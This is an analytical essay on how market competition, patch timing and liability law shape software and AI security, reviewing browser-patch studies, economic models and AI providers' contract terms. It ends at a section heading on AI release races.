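The reanalysis neither refutes nor confirms the 2010 study. The blogger calls the model's general quality very poor, and a severity score probably captures only part of why people report some flaws privately. A result that changes direction between years also depends heavily on how a researcher adjusts for the choice between public and private reporting. The disclosure threat is plausible and a published estimate supports it, but its size is quite uncertain.

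### Why cheap patches encourage early release

Fast repairs are less impressive if the vendor chose to release a product full of flaws. Arora and Telang had examined that choice with Jonathan Caulkins in a theoretical paper, *Sell First, Fix Later* (working paper 2003, published 2006).

The model starts from a difference between software and physical goods. A carmaker that sells faulty cars has to repair each one, so the bill grows with the number sold. A software company writes a patch once and can copy it to every customer for almost nothing, so the repair cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows.

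Suppose a company can release a product now with a fault or spend six months removing the fault. Releasing now brings in an extra $10 per customer. The fault costs each customer $3 before it is repaired, and the company has to lower its price by that amount.

If the product is physical and each repair costs $8, early release loses the company $1 per customer, however many customers there are. If the product is software and one $5 million patch fixes it for everyone, early release earns $7 per customer before the cost of the patch, so it is profitable with more than about 714,000 customers. In the model, market size also affects the quality of software at release but not the quality of physical goods.

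Decisions about when to release software and how much to invest in patching it also reinforce each other. A company that invests more in patching has more reason to release earlier, because each remaining bug does less damage. Arora and colleagues found that, for comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a monopolist selling physical goods, but invests more in fixing it afterwards.

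In the model, the software monopolist releases a product with fewer bugs, but later than is best for society. This is probably because the company counts only the money it can collect, while customers also benefit from using the product sooner. Suppose six months of earlier use is worth $15 to each customer in the example, of which the company collects $10 before the price cut. The table shows the gain from releasing early. The last column also includes $10 of harm to outsiders for each copy sold, a cost that the model's result does not depend on.

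| Number of customers | Company | Company and customers together | Everyone, including outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | −$0.8m | $2.2m | −$3.8m |
| 2 million | $9m | $19m | −$1m |

With 600,000 customers, the company waits even though it and its customers would together gain from early release, which matches the model's result. If the fault also harms outsiders, waiting is better, and with two million customers the company releases too early. The finding that a monopolist is too slow is therefore little reassurance where most of the harm falls on people who never bought the product.

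The 2003 paper extends the model to two competing firms. The firm whose product customers value more always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at release, but it then invests more in patches. Arora and colleagues argue that customers are still better off, because they can use the product sooner and receive better support.

This is more consistent with the shared-flaw study than it may seem, because competition could make vendors faster at repairs but less careful before release. A researcher who measured only the repairs would report an improvement. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can also change it for all users at once, so it has a similar reason to release early. Releasing early and repairing later may be reasonable for everyday failures, but it is a bad approach to large-scale harm, which a later repair cannot undo.

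### What patch time can measure

Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, argues for using patch time as a measure of a vendor's effort. Each day without a patch exposes users to more risk. How soon a vendor acts depends on the cost of the repair and on how much of its users' losses it treats as its own. If repair costs are similar across vendors, differences in patch time give some evidence about incentives. Researchers can also observe patch dates, whereas companies rarely publish their security spending.

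But patch time doesn't measure how many flaws there were to fix. Suppose one vendor releases a product with ten flaws and repairs each in 20 days, while another releases a product with two flaws and repairs each in 60 days. The first vendor is three times as fast, but its customers are exposed for 200 days, counting each flaw separately, compared with 120 days for the second vendor's customers. A hurried update can also do harm, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

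Release schedules also distort the measure. Under Microsoft's monthly schedule, a repair that just misses the release day may wait about four weeks. This lengthens Microsoft's patch time even if it worked as quickly as a rival without a schedule.

Differences in patch time between organisations can be much larger than any effect of competition in these studies. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) examines publicly recorded flaws from 2009 to 2024. Some organisations, including prominent open-source providers, had a median patch time of under five days. Others, often commercial software vendors, had medians of 2,000 to 4,000 days, or roughly five to eleven years. Such long delays are unlikely to reflect effort alone, and some may come from how the databases record dates. Some flaws are also harder to fix than others. This may still partly affect the shared-flaw study,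 because it compares flaws that affect many vendors with flaws that affect few.

The number of vendors that share a flaw is also a poor guide to market concentration. In a market with an HHI close to 1, a near-monopolist may share a flaw with 20 companies in other industries, none of which compete with it. In a market with ten equal competitors, and so an HHI of 0.10, each may have written its own code, so that every flaw affects only one of them.

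The shared-flaw study shows only what happens when a rival has the same problem at the same time, not the general effect of having more rivals. Jo measured concentration directly in the web browser market and found that vendors released patches sooner when they had fewer competitors.

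## Web browsers: fewer competitors and faster repairs

Web browsers are free, so their makers have to attract users with a better product rather than a lower price. They earn their money from search engines, which pay for the searches a browser sends them, so each extra user is valuable. According to Jo, Google paid Apple $1 billion in 2014 to be the built-in search engine in Safari, and Mozilla, the foundation behind Firefox, earned more than 90% of its revenue from similar deals. Jo studied how the number of competitors affects one part of browser quality, security, first with a mathematical model and then with ten years of patch records.

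### A contest for users who pay nothing

In Jo's model, *n* firms each offer a free browser, and each user brings in revenue *a*. A share *B* of all users are loyal, meaning they keep their browser regardless of its security. Economists call a firm's loyal users its installed base. The other users divide among the browsers in proportion to security, so a browser twice as secure as its only rival gets two-thirds of them. A firm that chooses security level *s* pays φ*s*²/2, where φ sets how expensive security is. This cost doesn't depend on how many users the firm has, and it quadruples when the security level doubles.

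Write *b* for the firm's own loyal users and *S* for the security levels of all firms added together. The firm's profit is

*a*[*b* + (1 − *B*)*s*/*S*] − φ*s*²/2.

A firm improves its security until a little more would cost as much as it earns. The extra cost is φ*s*, and the extra revenue is *a*(1 − *B*)(*S* − *s*)/*S*². If all firms end up at the same level, *S* equals *ns*, and the two sides balance when

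*s* = √[(1 − *B*)(*n* − 1)*a* / (*n*²φ)].

Multiplying each firm's spending by the number of firms gives the industry's total, *a*(1 − *B*)(*n* − 1)/(2*n*). The table shows both results with no loyal users and with *a* and φ set to 1.

| Number of firms | Security of each browser | Spending per firm | Industry spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.094 | 0.375 |
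| 8 | 0.33 | 0.055 | 0.44 |

A monopolist spends nothing on security, because its users have no other browser to switch to and everyone who needs a browser already has one. A firm spends the most when it has exactly one competitor. If one of two equal firms makes its browser 1% more secure, it gains about 0.25% of the market. One of eight equal firms gains only 0.11% from the same improvement, which costs just as much to make.

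When the number of firms grows from two to eight, the industry's spending rises by 75% but the security of each browser falls by a third, because eight teams separately pay for work that two teams did before.

In the model, however, firms provide security only because they compete, and firms that agreed to maximise their combined profit would provide none. Its results imply that a few competitors are better than many, but that even many are better than a monopoly.

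Loyal users weaken a firm's incentive to invest because it keeps them whether it invests or not. If half of all users are loyal, each browser's security is 29% lower than if none are, whatever the number of firms. With two firms and three-quarters of users loyal, each browser's security is 0.25, which is lower than with eight firms and no loyal users. Security would be the same in both markets if about 56% of the duopoly's users were loyal. We can therefore infer little about security from the number of firms unless we also know how many users would switch.

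Jo notes that people may stay loyal because switching is a nuisance or because they know too little about security to compare browsers. Users can hardly judge the risk of large-scale harm in advance, so nearly all of them would behave as if they were loyal when it comes to that risk. *B* would then be close to 1, and security would be close to zero however many firms compete.

The formula includes the total share of loyal users, *B*, but not each firm's own share, so a firm with a huge installed base chooses the same security as a rival with none, because both are competing for the same undecided users. Jo assumes that practically all loyal users belong to the dominant firm, so that its growth raises *B*, and concludes that it invests less as it grows. But a higher *B* would make its small rivals invest less too. The model therefore gives a reason to expect slow repairs throughout a market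 with a dominant firm, but not to expect that firm to be slower than its rivals.

### Ten years of browser patches

Jo's 2017 draft covers 586 browser flaws that vendors learned of and fixed between January 2007 and December 2016. The records come from three programmes that report flaws privately to vendors. Two of them, the Zero Day Initiative and iDefense, pay outside researchers for their discoveries, and the third is Google's Project Zero. The programmes record the day they told the vendor, so Jo could directly measure the time to a patch, which averaged 100 days and ranged from 0 to 302.

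Jo found between four and eight competitors at any time, counting every vendor with more than 0.5% of the market. The HHI averaged 0.31, about the same as for AI assistants today, measured by number of users. Jo then estimated how patch time varied with concentration among flaws of similar type and severity, controlling for the vendor, the age of the browser version and a steady trend over time. The draft uses ordinary regression and negative binomial regression, which is designed for counts such as numbers of days.

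| Change | Days saved, ordinary regression | Days saved, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| One competitor fewer | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| HHI higher by 0.1 | 8.5 | 11.4 |
| Severity higher by one point out of ten | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Firefox instead of Internet Explorer | 24 | 26 |
| Timely disclosure | 49 | 48 |
| Each later quarter | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A vendor with one fewer competitor released its patch about five days sooner. If that holds across the whole range, going from eight competitors to four would cut about 22 days from an average of 100. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 10 days per competitor. The general trend of 1.5 days a quarter added up to nearly 60 days over the decade, much more than the effect of concentration.

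Jo also reports that the benefit of having fewer competitors is weaker for a highly dominant vendor, defined as one whose browser has at least 40% of the market or, in a second test, at least 50%.

### Problems with the evidence

Three-quarters of the flaws in Jo's sample (441) were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and only 32 were in Chrome. In the US National Vulnerability Database for the same years, each of the two accounted for roughly 30% of browser flaws. The study therefore mostly measures how fast Microsoft repaired one browser as the market changed. Jo's adjustment for each vendor's average speed doesn't solve this, because Microsoft may have sped up or slowed down for reasons unrelated to competition.

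Another limitation is that the 586 flaws provide at most 40 separate measurements of concentration, because all vendors face the same number of competitors in a given quarter. Jo calculated the margins of error as if every flaw were separate evidence, which probably makes the five-day result look more certain than it is.

There tended to be fewer competitors later in the decade, when vendors were fixing flaws faster anyway. Jo controls for a steady trend, but that can't account for a sudden change, such as the launch of Project Zero in 2014 with its 90-day deadline for vendors. The sample also leaves out flaws that vendors had not fixed by the end of 2016. A flaw reported that October appears only if its vendor fixed it within three months, so repairs in the last quarters look faster than they were.

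The 49-day effect of disclosure is larger, but there is a good chance that much of it is reverse causation. Jo's text counts disclosure as timely if it came within the three, four or six months set by each programme's policy, while a table in the same draft uses 90 days for all of them. Under either definition, a quick patch can itself make the disclosure timely, because programmes such as Project Zero publish the details once the vendor has released a fix.

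Suppose vendors fix four flaws after 40, 80, 150 and 200 days, and a programme always publishes each flaw on the day it is patched. The first two disclosures meet a 90-day limit and the last two miss it. Patches take an average of 60 days in the "timely" group and 175 in the late group, a difference of 115 days, even though disclosure had no effect on any vendor. The earlier study by Arora and colleagues is better evidence of disclosure's effect because it looked at whether a patch became more likely after disclosure.

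Jo's claim about dominant vendors has the least support. Only about 76 flaws were in a browser with at least 40% of the market, and about 53 in one with at least half. The effect of dominance is statistically significant in the negative binomial regressions but not in the ordinary ones. The negative binomial regressions also show that severe flaws took longer to fix and that patch times grew over the decade. Both results contradict Jo's other estimates, so there may have been an error in fitting these regressions.

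Even at face value, the results differ from Jo's summary that dominant vendors are slower. In the ordinary regression with the 40% threshold, dominance changes patch time by 42.5 − 8.9*n* days, where *n* is the number of firms in the market. With four firms, the dominant one is about 7 days slower than it would otherwise be. With seven, which is close to the average in the data, it is 20 days faster. Losing a competitor adds 3.6 days to a dominant vendor's patch time but shortens other vendors' by 5.4. If this pattern is real, concentration speeds up patching only until one firm becomes dominant, but the data are too limited to establish it.

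The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), uses patches from 2009 to 2018. Its abstract again reports that higher concentration can make a vendor respond faster, and that this benefit weakens when the vendor becomes excessively dominant. The abstract gives no effect in days, so the figures above come only from the 2017 draft. The new period is a modest check on the first result, because eight of its ten years were also in the draft. It drops two early years and adds two later ones, by which time Chrome had more than half of the market.

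### Chrome and Safari

Chrome's record suggests that a large market share does not by itself make a vendor slow to fix security flaws. In August 2023, Chrome still had more than half of the world's users, compared with a quarter for Safari and under 6% each for Firefox and Microsoft's Edge, according to DFRLab's *Homogeneity and Concentration in the Browser* (2023). Yet a Project Zero researcher quoted in the blog post *The Time to Fix Web Security Bugs* found that Chrome was the fastest of three browsers, taking 30 days from the report of a flaw to the release of a fix. Project Zero belongs to Google, so this finding should be treated with some caution.

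A browser engine turns a web page's code into what the user sees. Apple required every browser on the iPhone to use WebKit, Apple's own engine, so an iPhone owner who installed a rival browser still depended on Apple for many security fixes. Apple argued that the rule let it update everyone quickly. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, compared the engines in an appendix to *Mobile browsers and cloud gaming* (2024). It found that WebKit had fewer known flaws than the engines behind Chrome and Firefox, but that Apple took longer to fix flaws and released updates less often.

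The regulator warned that the data were too limited for firm conclusions about which engine was safer. Still, the slower vendor was the one whose iPhone users couldn't switch engines, and the faster vendor had the larger market share. This fits Jo's idea about loyal users better than it fits a simple link between size and slow repairs.

### Why the shared-flaw study found the opposite

Arora and colleagues found that vendors repaired a flaw faster when a rival had it too. This conflicts only slightly with Jo's result, because Jo counted all the vendors in the market, whether or not they had the flaw.

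Both effects can exist at once. Suppose vendors take 90 days to fix an unshared flaw in a market with four firms and 112 days in a market with eight, as Jo's estimate would suggest. Suppose also that sharing a flaw with a rival shortens the repair by 40 days in either market. Vendors in the smaller market then fix both types of flaw faster, taking 90 days rather than 112 for unshared flaws and 50 rather than 72 for shared ones. But within each market, a researcher who compares shared flaws with unshared ones will find that rivals speed up repairs. If 70% of flaws are shared in the larger market and 10% in the smaller, the larger market is slightly faster on average, at 84 days compared with 86.

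Jo's data include some flaws shared by more than one browser, each counted once for every browser affected, but the draft doesn't estimate their effect separately. A study that did so for several markets could test whether this reconciliation is right.

Loyal users may also explain part of the difference. When vendors share a flaw, customers can easily compare repair dates, so some who would normally not switch may notice that their vendor is late, which temporarily lowers *B*. They cannot make this comparison with an additional competitor that doesn't have the flaw.

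Jo's explanation is that browsers are free. Arora and colleagues studied many kinds of software, and a vendor that charges for its product can compete on price as well as quality. A browser maker can compete only on quality, and in Jo's model a firm gains more users from a given improvement when it has fewer rivals. This explanation is plausible, but economists who have modelled both paid and free products reach nearly the opposite conclusion about which kind benefits from competition.

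### Paid and free products when attackers prefer large targets

The model comes from de Cornière and Taylor (2024), in *A Model of Information Security and Competition*, which appeared in print in *Marketing Science* in 2026. It adds attackers, who are absent from Jo's model. A firm that has fixed a share σ of its flaws stops that share of attacks. An attacker who succeeds gains *h* for each of the firm's customers, and goes ahead if the expected gain is more than the attack costs. Attack costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the firm serves a share *m* of all customers, the number of attacks is *h*(1 − σ)*m*, and the number that succeed is

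*h*(1 − σ)²*m*.

Security counts twice in the model because it discourages attackers and also stops some of those who try. If *h* is 1, a firm with half of all customers expects 0.5 successful attacks when it has fixed none of its flaws and 0.125 when it has fixed half of them. Doubling a firm's customers doubles the successful attacks it expects. As evidence that attackers prefer large targets, de Cornière and Taylor cite the prices buyers pay for undisclosed flaws. A flaw in Firefox was worth about 20% as much as a similar one in Chrome.

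Some customers are savvy: they can see how secure each product is and take it into account. The rest ignore security but still suffer when attackers get in. Firms first choose how secure to make their products. If they charge for their products, they then set prices. If they rely on advertising, they earn a fixed amount per user.

When firms charge for their products, better security pushes prices down. Savvy customers know that a popular product attracts more attacks, so a firm that cuts its price and gains customers becomes less attractive to the next customer. Price cuts therefore win less business, and prices stay high. Better security removes this worry, so firms compete harder on price. It also lowers each firm's expected losses per customer, which tempts it to cut prices further. Both firms foresee this and hold back on security. They hold back more when more customers are savvy, because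 those customers' worry about attacks keeps prices high.

A monopolist faces no price war and can charge more for a safer product, so it takes its customers' losses into account and chooses the level of safety that is best for itself and its customers together. In their 2021 working paper, de Cornière and Taylor add that this requires enough savvy customers, since otherwise the firm gains little from pleasing them.

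When products are free, the results reverse. A monopolist can't charge for better security, so it provides too little. Two rivals use security to win savvy users from each other, and may spend more on it than is best for firms and users combined.

The next table applies the formulas with advertising revenue set to 5 per user and all other quantities set to 1, including the attackers' gain, the cost of security, the damage to the firm and the loss to each customer. The single firm serves as many customers as each of the two rivals. The best level for firms and customers together is 0.60.

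| Market | Security if customers pay | Security if advertisers pay |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Two firms, no savvy customers | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Two firms, half savvy | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Two firms, all savvy | 0.33 | 0.77 |

In this example, adding a second firm makes a paid product less secure, but makes a free one more secure if any users are savvy. The figure for a single firm selling a paid product assumes that the firm wants to keep some savvy customers. Users switch more readily between similar products, which raises security when the products are free. When they are paid, lower profit on each customer exactly offsets the effect of the extra switching.

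This is hard to reconcile with the view that the patch studies disagree because browsers are free. The study that covered many kinds of software found that competition speeds up patches, while the one on free browsers found faster patches with fewer competitors. De Cornière and Taylor call the evidence mixed. But for free products they compare one firm with two, and security also rises at that step in Jo's model. Jo's data always include at least four vendors, so they can't show what happens when a monopolist gets its first competitor.

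For paid products, adding a third firm to a duopoly can improve security again, because each firm's security choice then has less influence on its rivals' prices. In de Cornière and Taylor's numerical example with three firms, average security was highest when the firms were equal in size (an HHI of 0.33) and fell as one or two firms came to dominate. Paid software can therefore be more secure with one firm or several equal firms than with two.

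Another result is that counting break-ins could lead a buyer to choose the worse product. If two paid products are very similar, one firm may invest more in security, charge less and win most of the customers. It then suffers more successful attacks than its less secure rival because it is a much larger target. Arce describes a related possibility, in which better security attracts users and those users then attract attackers.

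These models differ, however, on how a vendor responds when a rival adds security. In Arce's model the vendor adds more of its own, whereas in de Cornière and Taylor's model of paid products it cuts back. Part of the reason may be that Arce has attackers choose between the two vendors, while de Cornière and Taylor assume that one firm's defences don't push attackers towards the other, since there are plenty of targets in other industries.

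The fear of a price war also depends on attackers preferring large targets. De Cornière and Taylor compare their results with a standard model of product quality without attackers. In that model, more savvy customers lead to better products whether users or advertisers pay. The standard model is probably the better guide to everyday reliability failures, such as crashes or wrong answers, because these don't become more likely for each user as a product becomes popular.

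Neither Jo nor de Cornière and Taylor include harm to outsiders, which would raise the ideal level of security. In the example above, two advertising-funded firms with half of their users savvy choose a security level of 0.68, above the ideal of 0.60. If each successful attack also did as much damage to outsiders as to the firm, the ideal would rise to 0.71, and the same firms would be spending too little.

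## Who pays when software fails: liability law and market power

A browser maker can ignore harm to outsiders because outsiders rarely make it pay, but liability law could change that. In the earlier calculation, a firm without rivals skipped a safety test that would save it $4 million in damages but ran one that would save it $12 million. If makers had to pay for all $60 million of the harm the test prevented, every firm would run it, with or without rivals. How competition affects safety therefore depends partly on how much of the harm the maker has to pay for, and software makers have usually paid for very little.

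### How software makers avoid paying

A business that loses money because of faulty software can sue under its contract or in tort, the branch of law that covers wrongs outside any contract. American courts generally award tort damages for injury and damaged property, but tort law doesn't generally make developers pay for purely financial losses caused by bad code (Musser 2025, *Software Torts and Software Contracts*). Courts leave those losses to the contract, which is usually a licence written by the vendor, and the licence excludes them too. Lawfare's *Bad Code* discusses decisions in which courts have also interpreted such licences against users.

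Harm from software is also hard to trace to one party. Hackers may exploit a flaw that the vendor created but the victim failed to patch. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2023), in *Upgraded software and embedded improvements*, tracked the web servers of more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations from 2000 to 2018. Nearly 76% of them left severe flaws unpatched for at least six months after a fix came out. Announcing that an update fixed a severe flaw did not make organisations install it sooner. A vendor that is sued can often cite this kind of neglect in its defence.

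According to Musser, most reform proposals would make developers pay for flaws that hackers exploit but not for other flaws. Such a rule would not have covered the CrowdStrike outage, which involved no attack. It would also exclude most everyday AI failures, such as an invented legal citation.

### The terms of two AI providers

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer their services "as is". In OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), consumers accept that they use the model's answers at their "sole risk". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) use nearly the same words. The table compares these contracts with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement.

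| Contract | Most the company will pay the customer | Claims by other people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more | Business users cover claims arising from their use |
| Anthropic, consumers | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is more | Users cover claims arising from their use |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | OpenAI covers intellectual-property claims; customers cover claims about their own applications |
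| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees | Anthropic covers intellectual-property claims; customers cover claims about their data or misuse |

Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover up to $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. A company that pays Anthropic $50,000 a year and loses $2 million when an AI agent deletes its records could recover at most 2.5% of the loss. It might recover nothing, because the contract also excludes liability for lost data and lost profits.

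Intellectual property claims are an exception. Both companies agree to defend business customers against them, with no cap on the cost. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, extend this to claims over the model's output. AI providers can evidently accept open-ended liability for some risks. Competition may work here because corporate lawyers understand copyright risk and can compare providers' promises. Neither company makes a similar promise about false or dangerous answers.

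In this comparison, the smaller company has slightly harsher consumer terms, though one might expect a dominant firm to impose harsher ones because its customers have nowhere else to go. Two companies are too few to show how market power affects terms, and large customers may negotiate better terms in private. But harsh terms can also persist in a market with many competitors if few customers read them.

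These contracts bind only the people who accept them. A bystander injured by an AI system never agreed to a cap of $100, so most victims of a large-scale disaster could sue for the full harm. They would still have to prove who caused it, and the company would need enough money to pay.

### Buyers who misjudge the risk

In economists' traditional model of product liability, neither the liability rule nor the number of firms affects safety. Daughety and Reinganum explain why in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (2016). Suppose a precaution adds $3 to the cost of each copy and reduces the expected harm to its buyer from $10 to $4. If the maker pays for harm, it spends $3 to save $6. If buyers bear the harm, they will pay $6 more for the safer copy. A monopolist and a competitive firm both take the precaution under either rule.

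This result holds only if buyers know the risk. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1983) compares three liability rules when buyers underestimate the risk: strict liability, under which the maker always pays for harm; negligence, under which the maker pays only if it took too little care; and no liability. Strict liability is best in a competitive market. Negligence is better when the maker has enough market power, and with even more market power, no liability may be best.

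A monopolist sells too little because it keeps its price high, and strict liability adds the cost of accidents to that price. Polinsky and Rogerson explain in a 1982 working paper that under a negligence rule, the maker still takes proper care but buyers bear the remaining losses. Because buyers underestimate those losses, they buy more, which partly offsets the effect of the monopolist's high price.

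In this example, a product costs $4 a copy to make. A $2 precaution reduces the expected harm to each user from $5 to $2, but buyers ignore the harm. The most any buyer would pay is $20, and the price must fall by $1 for each extra million copies sold. The net benefit in the table is the product's value to its users minus all costs and harm.

| Rule | Harm per copy | Copies sold with many rivals | Net benefit | Copies sold by a monopolist | Net benefit |
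|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2 | 12m | $72m | 6m | $54m |
| Negligence | $2 | 14m | $70m | 7m | $59.5m |
| No liability | $5 | 16m | $48m | 8m | $56m |

Strict liability is the best rule when firms compete but the worst under monopoly. If the precaution prevented only $2.50 of harm, no liability would be best under monopoly, with a net benefit of $60 million.

The only argument for weaker liability here is that it increases sales, since it never makes a copy safer. This limits how far the argument applies to AI. A company that gives its chatbot away isn't limiting use by charging a high price, so there is no shortage to correct. And if a product harms outsiders, each extra sale adds to that harm. In the example, strict liability becomes the best rule to apply to the monopolist again once each copy does more than $5.50 of harm to outsiders that the maker doesn't pay for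 under any of the rules.

### Large firms, small firms and bankruptcy

Safety work often costs the same no matter how many people use the product. Daughety and Reinganum added such a fixed cost to the traditional model and found that each firm then invests less as the number of firms grows. Suppose a $40 million research programme would reduce expected losses by $1 per user. A firm with 100 million users would gain by paying for it. If four firms had 25 million users each, none would pay for it for that reason alone, even if the law made them cover every loss.

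Competition for customers has the opposite effect. In the model, a safer product takes sales from rivals, especially when customers see the products as close substitutes. With enough similar rivals, firms can spend more on safety than is best for society, because taking a customer from a rival benefits the firm more than it benefits society. But this depends on customers anticipating the losses they will bear, and the version in the 2016 chapter leaves out harm to third parties, so the model describes everyday failures better than large-scale ones.

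Because of bankruptcy, liability also gives large firms a stronger incentive than small ones to invest in safety. A company can't pay out more than it has, so the threat of damages beyond that amount gives it no further reason to be careful. Suppose a $20 million test lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.4%, preventing $60 million of expected harm. A firm worth $50 billion could pay the full damages, so it runs the test. A start-up worth $1 billion can lose only that amount, so the test would save it just $6 million, and the start-up skips the test.

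A firm needs about $3.3 billion in assets before the test is worth running. Two firms worth $2 billion each would skip it, but they would run it if they merged. This is an argument for concentration, though it weakens as accidents get larger. In a $1 trillion disaster, the $50 billion firm could pay for only 5% of the harm. Large firms can also limit what they pay by putting a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets, or by outlasting victims in court. Compulsory insurance would give small firms more reason to be careful, if insurers charged less to firms that test and had enough money to cover a disaster.

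Some harm builds up from several companies' products, so victims can't tell which one caused it. Daughety and Reinganum give the example of mercury from different kinds of fish. American courts have sometimes divided damages by market share, most famously in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* in 1980. If the harm grows with the square of total exposure, this rule charges each firm too little, because a firm that adds to the exposure also increases the damages its rivals owe. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, multiplying each firm's damages by 2*n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of equal firms, corrects this. The multiplier rises with the number of firms, from 1.33 for two to 1.6 for four, and the extra money goes to the state.

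### Paying for losses, patches or standards

A government could also make vendors pay for something other than the damage. August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, compared three policies in a mathematical model:

- **Loss liability:** the vendor compensates users for damage from attacks.
- **Patch liability:** the vendor pays some or all of what it costs users to test and install patches.
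- **Security standards:** the government requires a certain level of security before release.

Users in the model can skip patches, which puts other users at risk. The best policy depends mainly on the frequency of zero-day attacks, which occur before a patch exists.

| Zero-day attacks | Cost of installing patches | Result when the vendor can invest in security |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently rare | Any | Standards can be better than either kind of liability |
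| Common | Not too high | Making the vendor pay part of the patching cost works best |
| Common | High | Neither kind of liability is effective |

*A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a short account of the model, finds that loss liability mostly leaves society worse off. Vendors may invest more in security, but they also raise prices to reduce the number of users who could claim against them. Losses can grow faster than sales because unpatched users endanger each other. If each user's risk is proportional to the number of users, doubling the users quadruples what the vendor owes. However, August and Tunca found that loss liability can increase both security investment and overall welfare when zero-day attacks are rare enough.

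Patch liability works through users' behaviour. A vendor could, for example, give a discount to customers who install patches promptly. The web-server study suggests that users' patching could improve a lot. But Apache, the software it examined, comes from volunteers and a non-profit foundation, so there is no ordinary vendor to hold liable. It would be similarly difficult to make the developers of freely downloadable AI models pay.

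The model is less useful for an AI system that runs on the provider's own computers, because the provider can install a repair for everyone. It also concerns losses within a network of software users, while an AI disaster could mostly hurt people outside that network. In that case, a vendor that raised its price and sold less would at least reduce the danger to others.

### The law in December 2026

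The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but they don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. The maker is also responsible for failing to supply necessary security updates.

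Companies can't use contract terms to avoid this liability, so the caps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts would not limit such a claim. Both companies apply their caps only as far as the law permits, and OpenAI has separate terms for European consumers.

The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost data. It excludes property used only for business and data used for professional purposes. If a faulty diagnostic system injured a patient, the patient could claim, but the hospital could not use the Directive to recover income it lost while the system was down. Free, open-source software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt. The Directive doesn't require makers to carry insurance, so a small firm can go bankrupt before paying.

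The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is closer to August and Tunca's security standards. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers of connected products, including software, to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. This duty starts on 11 September 2026. The main duties, such as designing products securely and fixing flaws throughout a support period, start on 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act covers online services mainly when they are part of a connected product, so it may not apply to an AI model that people use only through a website.

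The companion AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to sue over AI when the victim has to prove fault. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement. Claims for purely financial loss therefore still depend on each country's own law.

The United States has no general federal law on software liability. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) says the American system cannot hold vendors liable for any losses, "economic or otherwise". That description now looks too strong for cases in which people are injured. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used heavily before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The companies agreed to settle in January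 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. In August 2025, the parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI on similar grounds.

Liability caps in contracts are also being challenged in court. Delta Air Lines puts its losses from the CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike has argued that the contract limits its liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, a serious degree of carelessness that can override such a cap. If claims like this succeed, a dominant supplier could owe much more than its contracts suggest, because a single fault can affect so many customers.

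Lawmakers disagree about how liable AI developers should be. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. The RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professional use if they published enough about their models. Since January 2026, a California law has barred developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

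DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) found little sign of agreement among legal scholars on whether to base software liability on negligence or on defects in the product. *Standards for Software Liability* proposes basing liability on the product, but with a safe harbour (protection from lawsuits) based on how the maker developed it. The details could affect competition. If qualifying for a safe harbour cost $5 million a year, a leading AI developer could easily afford it, but the expense could put a small one out of business.

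It is also unclear how much any of these rules would change what companies do. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that product liability is hard to justify for a wide range of products, partly because the fear of losing sales often makes firms improve safety anyway. That argument is less convincing for software, whose buyers often cannot judge safety, and weaker still for harm to people who are not customers.

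The findings about liability and market structure come from models, and no prominent study appears to have measured software makers' safety effort before and after a change in their liability. One reason is that the law has rarely changed enough to study. In the nearest evidence, Temizkan and colleagues found that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure, but such pressure is different from having to pay for damage. Europe's new liability rules may offer a better test, since researchers could compare software that can injure people with software whose failures mostly cost businesses money. But reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act began only three months before those rules, so it will be hard to tell which caused any improvement in patch times.

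## Rival AI developers deciding when to release: three economic models

Besides liability for a careless release, a developer has to consider what it could lose to rivals by waiting. The patch studies provide little evidence about waiting, because they measure repairs to products already on sale. AI companies also haven't competed long enough for anyone to repeat Jo's browser study with release dates, so economists have mostly relied on mathematical models.

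### A race in which care costs speed

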